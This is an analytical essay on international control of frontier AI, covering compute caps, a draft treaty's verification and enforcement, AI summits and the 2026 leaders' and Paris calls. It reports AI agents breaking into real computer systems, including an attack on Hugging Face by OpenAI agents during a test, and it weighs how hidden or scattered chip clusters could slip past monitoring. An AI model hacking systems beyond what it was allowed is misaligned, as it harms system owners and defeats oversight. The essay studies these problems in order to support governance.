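*10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.*

Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that the owner achieves half the chip's peak speed and uses less precise arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast. That assumption is safer for a treaty, since a cheat would use whatever worked. On the same assumption, the chips would reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for advance approval, in 7.3 days. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore evade the approval rules quite easily, but would need much longer to break the outright ban.

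**Monitoring.** At registered sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some declared work to check that the operator had described it accurately. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training with 2025 methods needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would hinder training but still let finished models run. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military sites could have less intrusive arrangements.

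An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's proposals. The draft keeps Geneva's consensus rule but gives the veto to two countries instead of 128, so Brazil and Austria would have less power than they have in the CCW. Other parties could recommend amendments, but amendments adopted by the United States and China would take effect for everyone.

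The effect of a veto would also depend on what was being decided. Either the American or the Chinese inspectors could stop a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP by refusing to approve it. But the council would also need consensus to order an inspection of a suspected secret site, so on a plain reading the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this, and would give both of them everything the technical body learns.

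**Entry and withdrawal.** No article explains how a state joins. States would have a clear incentive to join because only parties could own clusters above the limit, and the technical body would normally refuse sales of AI chips to anyone else. A party could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a formula from older arms treaties. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, other parties could sabotage or bomb its facilities as a last resort if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

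These terms address a weakness of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left to continue its weapons programme. They also make joining a much larger decision. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, would be agreeing that it could never leave with that power intact. Scher and colleagues concede that no government has the political will for such an agreement. They suggest that Washington and Beijing begin with joint declarations, then notify each other of large training runs, and negotiate limits only after that.

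### How the caps compare with the largest models

When Aguirre proposed his cap in March 2025, it was above every existing model. A few months later, the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the cap, to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch had earlier found that the compute used for frontier models was growing four to five times a year. If that continued, the largest run would have reached 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, at least twice Aguirre's limit. The cap may therefore already require some company to stop, but this is an extrapolation, and companies publish too little for outsiders to confirm it.

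The draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have affected many developers from the start. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because some of the weights are already public, but could not train them much further.

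The two caps differ by a factor of a thousand because their proponents have different aims. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and leaves most other dangers to liability and licensing. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, that guessing too high could be fatal, and that the limit needs a margin for improvements in algorithms.

### Better algorithms

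The cap alone would not preserve this margin for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would in two years produce a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. In a little under six years, it would match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, even if every developer had obeyed the cap.

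The limit on unregistered chips would weaken at the same rate. Sixteen H100s need five years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Once algorithms were nine times as efficient, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in under seven months, and an inspector would see no more chips than before. On the draft's own assumptions, it would take less than three months.

Both proposals allow the caps to be lowered. Aguirre notes that the compute needed for image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year, and admits that a limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved as fast. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval.

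Requiring consensus would prevent either country from raising the computing limit alone, which Scher and colleagues present as a protection. But that limit has to keep falling just to cap capability at the same level, so a government that wanted looser rules would only have to veto each reduction.

This is a strong reason for the most controversial part of the draft, a ban on research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven in one step. Another such discovery could come without warning, and an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute.

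To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. They also acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware might pursue a new approach unnoticed. A cap on computing power is attractive because chips are physical and scarce, so they can be counted, but it also depends on monitoring research into better algorithms, which is much less reliable.

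The research ban also revives the arguments over definitions. It covers work that would "materially advance toward ASI" but allows application-specific research, for example in medicine. A method that makes medical models much cheaper to train might well do the same for general ones. The draft has the technical body decide such cases, which should be quicker than getting 128 delegations to agree on a definition.

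### Compute used after training

A cap on training would not stop developers from improving a model's performance by giving it more computation when it answers. OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, made this approach prominent by letting models work through a problem at length before replying. A developer could also run thousands of copies of an existing model on a research project without further training.

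Aguirre covers this by limiting computing speed and counting the computation behind each output. His limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is generous. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) it produces, so a model with a trillion parameters could produce about 50 million tokens a second. Copies serving separate customers would presumably count separately unless they exchanged results, so inspectors would have to know which copies were doing so and therefore shared one allowance.

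The MIRI draft has no comparable limit on running models. Scher and colleagues argue that checking whether somebody is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so the omission seemed tolerable. They warned that this could change if governments delayed, and that models able to do AI research would require far more intrusive controls.

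That judgement is becoming outdated faster than the rest of the draft. By September 2026 FLI was demanding immediate limits on the use of AI to build better AI, and much of that work consists of running existing models. A ban on larger training runs would still slow that work, but companies could keep using the models they had to look for better algorithms, and governments would have to rely on the research ban to catch that.

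### Scattered and hidden chips

Someone could also divide a forbidden training run among small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 chips, at a cost of about $50 million in 2025 prices. At 40 per cent of peak performance, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if communication between sites caused no delay. In practice the run would take considerably longer, because ordinary internet links are far slower than those inside a data centre.

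The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal. It also caps the total memory of an unregistered cluster and bans research into training across scattered sites. But the parties would have to discover that the sites were linked, and they would promise only "reasonable efforts" to track chip sales. Aguirre's approved list of connections would be a stronger barrier if it worked, since a chip could block communication with chips at other sites.

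Hidden data centres are a bigger problem for a low cap than for a high one. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find each cluster, and how long the cluster would take to reach the two limits running at 40 per cent of peak performance.

| H100s | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Quite difficult | 5 years | 5,000 years |
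| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 9½ months |

Breaking Aguirre's cap within a year would require a site that satellites and power records would almost certainly reveal. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the MIRI cap within a month, and the MIRI proposal says it is uncertain whether anyone could find one. The search would rely on sales records, police searches, intelligence services and whistleblowers. A government that enforced the rules honestly could probably locate most clusters of that size. It is harder to see how outsiders would find one that the government was hiding, especially if that government could veto an inspection.

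The two proposals also differ over what to do about chips already in use. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips have the hardware for a first version of his controls, and that manufacturers could add many of the functions through software updates. Scher and colleagues, writing about remote controls in general, object that an owner could decline to install the update. They want inspectors to find the chips and have physical access to them, and they expect secure remote monitoring to take another two to five years to develop. Aguirre's version is plausible for a company that wants to stay in business and buy more chips, but Scher and colleagues have the better argument when a government already has the chips and intends to cheat.

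## AI summits and the 2026 leaders' call

Governments that want an agency or a cap on computing power first need a forum where they can agree on one. Since 2023 many of them have discussed frontier AI at summits, where the host chooses whom to invite and each government decides only for itself whether to approve a text. In September 2026 Finland and Norway collected leaders' signatures for a call to control frontier AI without holding a summit.

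### How a summit avoids a veto

The host's officials usually draft a declaration before the meeting, circulate it and accept the comments they want. Each government then decides whether to sign. If one refuses, the others can still adopt the declaration, whereas in the CCW a single refusal would block the text. The host can also leave out a government that it expects to obstruct. The Netherlands did not invite Russia to a summit on military AI in February 2023, and Britain did not invite it to the first AI summit that November.

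The summit declarations are voluntary, so a government can sign one and then ignore it without breaking any law. Powerful governments also keep some influence over the wording, because a host who wants their signatures will soften the draft in advance. But if a government wants too many concessions, the host can publish the text without its signature, which the chair of the expert group in Geneva cannot do.

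AI summits also lack continuity, because the host inherits no mandate and can change the subject. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India an AI Impact Summit. The parties to the CCW, by contrast, argue for days over a mandate because it will govern their work for years.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union backed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, SiliconANGLE (2023) reports. The United States and China both signed. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or, as Computer Weekly puts it, unintended issues of control. They promised to cooperate but set no limit on any model. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models.

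In Seoul in May 2024, a group of leaders signed a declaration and agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The UK government said that the institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States as a signatory, but not China. The ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, which is much more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, also promised to say in advance which risks they would consider intolerable.

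The United States and Britain did not sign the next text, in Paris in February 2025. According to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, a Lithuanian report, 61 countries did, including China, India, France and Germany. The signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised excessive regulation in his speech, and Emmanuel Macron answered soon afterwards that AI needed rules to move forward. The United States and Britain had nearly opposite reasons for refusing, though MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) groups their refusals together. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security.

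Ebo and Prizeman say that states in consensus forums hide behind one another's objections. Governments can't do this at a summit, because everyone can see which of them didn't sign. But the list of signatories doesn't show what changes would have persuaded the others to sign. Vance might have been satisfied with a shorter text, while the British government might have wanted a tougher one.

In February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both declined to sign the declaration at the previous summit in Paris. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still endorse the declaration,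 which did not require it to accept any.

The known requests from people with experience of the Geneva talks were modest. At Bletchley, Guterres asked for a global strategy based on multilateral cooperation. Bello, for the Future of Life Institute, asked the New Delhi organisers for more frequent summits and national contact points. Neither asked the hosts for a treaty, and neither is known to have cited what had happened to the weapons talks as a reason for these requests.

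### The summits on military AI

A parallel series of summits, mostly held under the name REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), covers military AI. They are the closest thing to a controlled comparison with the CCW, because many of the same governments discuss much the same technology without the CCW's consensus rule.

At the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to use the technology responsibly. Critics noted that it did not deal with weapons that kill without human intervention, the subject of the Geneva talks. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, but not China, backed a "blueprint for action" that included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries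 present signed a list of twenty principles, and neither the United States nor China signed. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

| Summit | Who backed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military AI) | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
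| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military AI) | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military AI) | 35 countries | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

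The United States and China both signed three of the seven texts, and those three required very little of them. As the military summits moved from a general appeal to more specific texts, they lost the support of China and then the United States. The change of government in Washington probably explains part of the American refusals. But the summits, where no country had a veto, still met some of the same reluctance as the Geneva talks within three years. Their hosts could publish the twenty principles with the signatures of 35 countries, whereas in the CCW any one of the fifty countries that did not sign could have blocked them.

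### A deadline for red lines

In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a civil society campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asked governments to reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable prohibitions, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025), and more than 300 have now signed, according to the campaign. They include Max Tegmark, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

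The organisers left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. The organisers' own examples combine two subjects that the Geneva campaigners mostly keep apart. One would prohibit weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. Others would prohibit AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, or that people could not shut down at once if they lost control of it.

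In the campaign's answers to common questions, the organisers also cite the land mine ban and the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated after leaving blocked forums, as proof that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" can make binding law even when the largest military powers refuse to join. This is one of the few places where advocates of limits on frontier AI explicitly use the humanitarian disarmament precedents. The organisers do not mention the CCW or its consensus rule, so their argument is about coalitions and only implies a lesson about voting.

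By the end of November 2026, governments had not concluded any such agreement. The organisers had suggested several steps towards one, but states had taken few of them. The New Delhi declaration contained no red lines. In June, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had a working lunch in Évian with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Tanner and colleagues report that, apart from children's safety, the leaders discussed AI mainly in terms of supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The Global Dialogue in July could not take binding decisions. The last suggested step was a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, and there was still no sign of either with a month left in the year.

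The deadline had a precedent. Axworthy's invitation in Ottawa led to a signed land mine treaty in fourteen months, and the red lines campaign allowed fifteen. But governments in Ottawa knew from the start what they wanted to ban, and Austria's officials were soon working on a draft. The red lines campaign gave states about the same time to both choose the prohibitions and negotiate them. Leaving the prohibitions undecided made the call easy to sign. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, could support the idea of red lines without accepting one that would stop their employers' work.

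The organisers recommend red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Gill had worried that consensus would produce a lowest-common-denominator treaty. The value of red lines depends on what they prohibit. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be valuable, but the United States and China had already agreed on the principle in 2024. A ban on AI that improves itself would matter more to people who fear superintelligence, and would require companies to give up far more.

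### The call of 21 September

The leaders' call came a year later, on the eve of the General Assembly's annual debate. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, recruited much of the coalition by telephone. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, Canada's Mark Carney replied to Støre's message within ten minutes, agreeing to join.

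*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) proposes that companies submit models to mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. The leaders also want governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to each other, and they want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

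Each part of that last passage would be difficult to carry out. An institution that "enables" verification might carry out inspections itself or only publish methods for others to use. If a meeting is to begin when a model crosses a threshold, somebody must set the threshold, and somebody with access to the model must notice when it is crossed. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the leaders specified no thresholds and created no agency or compulsory testing system. The verb "explore" is also mild. As supporters of a weapons treaty in Geneva would recognise, a government can agree to explore something without agreeing to negotiate.

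The call nonetheless goes further than the UN's Advisory Body, which had left such an institution for later. The leaders asked states to start looking into one now, citing as one reason recent cases in which AI systems had broken into real computer systems.

### Who signed it

Reports of the number of signatories differ because they count different things. The launch list has 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. It therefore covers 20 countries, the figure given in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) already listed 21 countries and the Commission. By the time of the Bridgetown summit in November, Gill counted 32 states and the Commission, according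 to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

France, Britain, China and the United States were not on the launch list. In November France cited the call approvingly in its own declaration, which is easily mistaken for joining it. Gill's total does not show whether France signed later.

The launch list overlaps only partly with the coalition for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The first signatories included Norway and Ireland, which had just got the expert group to accept their sentence on human judgment, and Germany, which had declared itself ready in 2025 to negotiate a weapons treaty. They also included Türkiye, which had abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. But Austria, Brazil and Belgium, which sponsored the proposal to open negotiations in Geneva, were not among them. This suggests that the call did not grow out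 of frustration with the CCW, since the sponsors of the weapons treaty would then probably have led it.

Stubb did mention autonomous weapons, the subject of the Geneva talks. DCNews, a Romanian outlet that relays his interview with Politico, lists his three main dangers of uncontrolled AI as biological weapons designed with AI, cyberattacks by autonomous agents, and robots that kill without human command. He said nothing in the interview about how states had tried to regulate autonomous weapons.

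Stubb and Støre also had different institutions in mind. Stubb personally prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to leave the choice open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN would be in charge. He was evidently thinking of Donald Trump. Støre said he would be encouraged if the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency took up the subject, because the UN is large and the G7 and G20 are more focused.

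The weapons talks illustrate the drawbacks of each preference. The United States and China could shut out the inspectors of Stubb's agency. The G20, a group of large economies, includes both countries and could move quickly if they wanted it to. But it decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so Støre's route would bring back the veto that the call had avoided, and it would exclude most of the world's governments. Støre may think that a smaller group reaches consensus more easily. The CCW's record with 128 parties doesn't refute that, but some of its strongest objectors are also in the G20.

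Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability" to help set rules and limits. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board coordinates financial regulators but cannot compel them. The Future of Life Institute considered these efforts too slow and wanted pressure on the companies instead. Nicolas Moës, who heads The Future Society, was more welcoming, but told NBC News that governments would need to back their words with diplomatic, political and financial capital, according to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*.

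### The Security Council and the Paris call

On 23 September, two days after the launch, the Security Council met at France's request to discuss AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the meeting that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions about AI by themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested both an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a system of evaluations to track progress worldwide. Kratsios replied for the United States that the speed of the technology was no reason to halt it or hold it back with new global governance structures.

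The heads of two leading American companies were therefore asking for international rules that their own government opposed. The Security Council could do little about their request because the United States has a veto there, but France could ask the companies themselves to sign.

Macron did this on 9 November, at a remote meeting of governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

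The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering both misuse and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public collection. They would also comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognised, with independent third parties to evaluate them. These commitments are more practical than most summit declarations. Comparable test results would help governments without their own laboratories, and a future agency would also need them.

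The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as the urgent priorities. The copy that the Canadian prime minister published leaves out verification. The omission may be an editing error. Delegates in Geneva could have negotiated late into the night over a difference of that size, whereas two signatories at a summit can each publish their own version.

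The French presidency's announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The promise to comply with national standards depends on what those standards require, so an American company that signed could keep it by following American rules, which are largely voluntary. At the same meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20 in 2027.

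### Bridgetown

The last meeting in the sequence took place in Barbados on Monday 23 November, two days after the CCW's review conference ended in Geneva. Guterres hosted it with Mia Mottley, the country's prime minister. Gill, who helped to organise it, said beforehand that the participants would not negotiate an outcome or discuss military AI. The United States sent a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend.

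Guterres used the occasion to ask UN members to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", dpa-AFX reports. He said it should include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Countries would keep their own systems but make them compatible. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he wanted members to develop the framework within a year and said he would advise his successor to make it a priority.

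Gill said the framework would give governments a structure on which to build their own safety arrangements, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Many governments have little to build on, and a warning about a dangerous model is of little use to those with nobody to act on it. Gill cited World Development Report figures that put the number of computer security incident response teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Guterres also proposed a fund for such countries, with a first target of about three billion dollars, but the hosts named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

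His request for AI was much softer than his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, a deadline the CCW had just missed. He repeated in Bridgetown that these weapons should be banned, although the subject was not on the agenda. He had five weeks left in office, and the deadline he gave the AI framework fell in his successor's term.

Mottley went further, agreeing when asked that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados and that her government should have a switch to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. In a video message, Macron similarly argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to get access to markets. He put the number of Paris signatories at 18 government leaders and 11 AI company leaders.

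### Models built in countries that do not sign

All these initiatives are weakened by their dependence on the United States and China, where the most capable AI models are mostly built. A coalition without those two countries can declare a weapon shameful and its members can give up their own, but they have few such models to give up. Many analysts told The Wall Street Journal that a global standards body would achieve little without American and Chinese support. The newspaper added that the countries that pushed hardest for global safeguards were mainly consumers of AI.

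Washington objects to the substance of the leaders' call, not just its wording. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. Under the executive order he signed in June, companies may voluntarily give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing and avoids the mandatory testing that the leaders want. The United States argues that new rules would slow the leading country while its rivals carried on. Støre's summary of what he heard from Trump was that only beating China mattered.

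China signed in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi, but it is also building its own forum. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The United States has meanwhile gathered partners for Pax Silica, a project to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan joined it in June 2026 and signed the leaders' call in September. The two commitments are compatible, but a government that relies on the United States for chips will think carefully before it restricts American models.

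The United States and China are also talking to each other. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that senior officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety. After Trump and Xi Jinping met that week, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. These talks could produce limits that the leading developers' own governments enforce, which no coalition of middle powers can do. So far they have produced a way to make contact in an emergency. The other governments are not part of the talks. Stubb hopes that both countries will find guardrails to be in their interest, but he cannot negotiate the bargain this depends on.

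One of the two main replies is market access, the argument that Macron and Mottley made. The countries that banned land mines had no leverage over an American manufacturer that sold only to the American army, but AI companies sell to banks, schools and ministries worldwide. The European Union alone has about 450 million people. A coalition with markets of that size could require any company selling there to pass independent tests, wherever it trained the model.

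The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which the red lines organisers cite for another purpose, is a good precedent. Its members agreed to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so that staying out became expensive. The United States, a leading producer of the chemicals, supported that treaty, but a ban on American models would have to work against American opposition. It could also deprive the coalition's own businesses of the best available tools, and the leaders themselves warned in their call against widening the gap in access to AI. A small country such as Barbados has no market that a company would miss, so Mottley's switch would need bigger countries to demand it too.

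Controlling market access also works better against some dangers than others. A government can keep an unsafe chatbot off the market, or at least fine the company that sells it. It has less power over a model that the developer uses only inside its own laboratory, or that an army buys from a domestic developer. The attack on Hugging Face in July, for example, came from OpenAI agents in a test. To prevent a similar attack, a coalition would have to make sales depend on how the company develops its models, including those it never sells. A law could require this, and evaluators with access to the laboratory could check compliance, but Washington could tell the company not to let them in. Free models are also hard to control this way, because anyone can download the weights and there may be no seller to exclude.

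In the summer of 2026 the European Union postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, which suggests that even a bloc with a large market hesitates to use this power. The evidence is indirect, because those duties apply more to particular uses of AI than to frontier models. But the delay does suggest that a coalition wanting to close its market to the leading companies would first have to overcome objections from its own industry.

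The other reply is that outsiders may later adopt an agreement's norm without joining it. Docherty argued this about weapons treaties, although the cluster munitions convention suggests that such restraint can fail when an army needs the weapon. For AI, the best evidence comes from companies. After the Seoul summit, several developers published frameworks with thresholds at which they would add safeguards or stop. OpenAI, for example, wrote that if a model reached the company's "critical" level of cyberattack capability, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Governments had obtained such promises without a treaty, and from companies in a country that later rejected international rules.

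But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them and can rewrite the framework. The norm against land mines was also easier to follow, because armies could usually tell whether they were laying them. A developer that believes it should stop before its model gains a dangerous capability may not know when the model has one. Even if it knows, it will fall behind competitors if it stops alone.

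The coalition's most realistic gains therefore depend on the companies that signed in Paris. If Anthropic and OpenAI publish comparable test results and open their laboratories to independent evaluators, the institution that Stubb and Støre want could at least learn when a model has crossed a threshold and convene governments, even without an American signature. The US government would still have to let the companies share what they know, and after the export-control order against Anthropic, they know it can overrule their promises.
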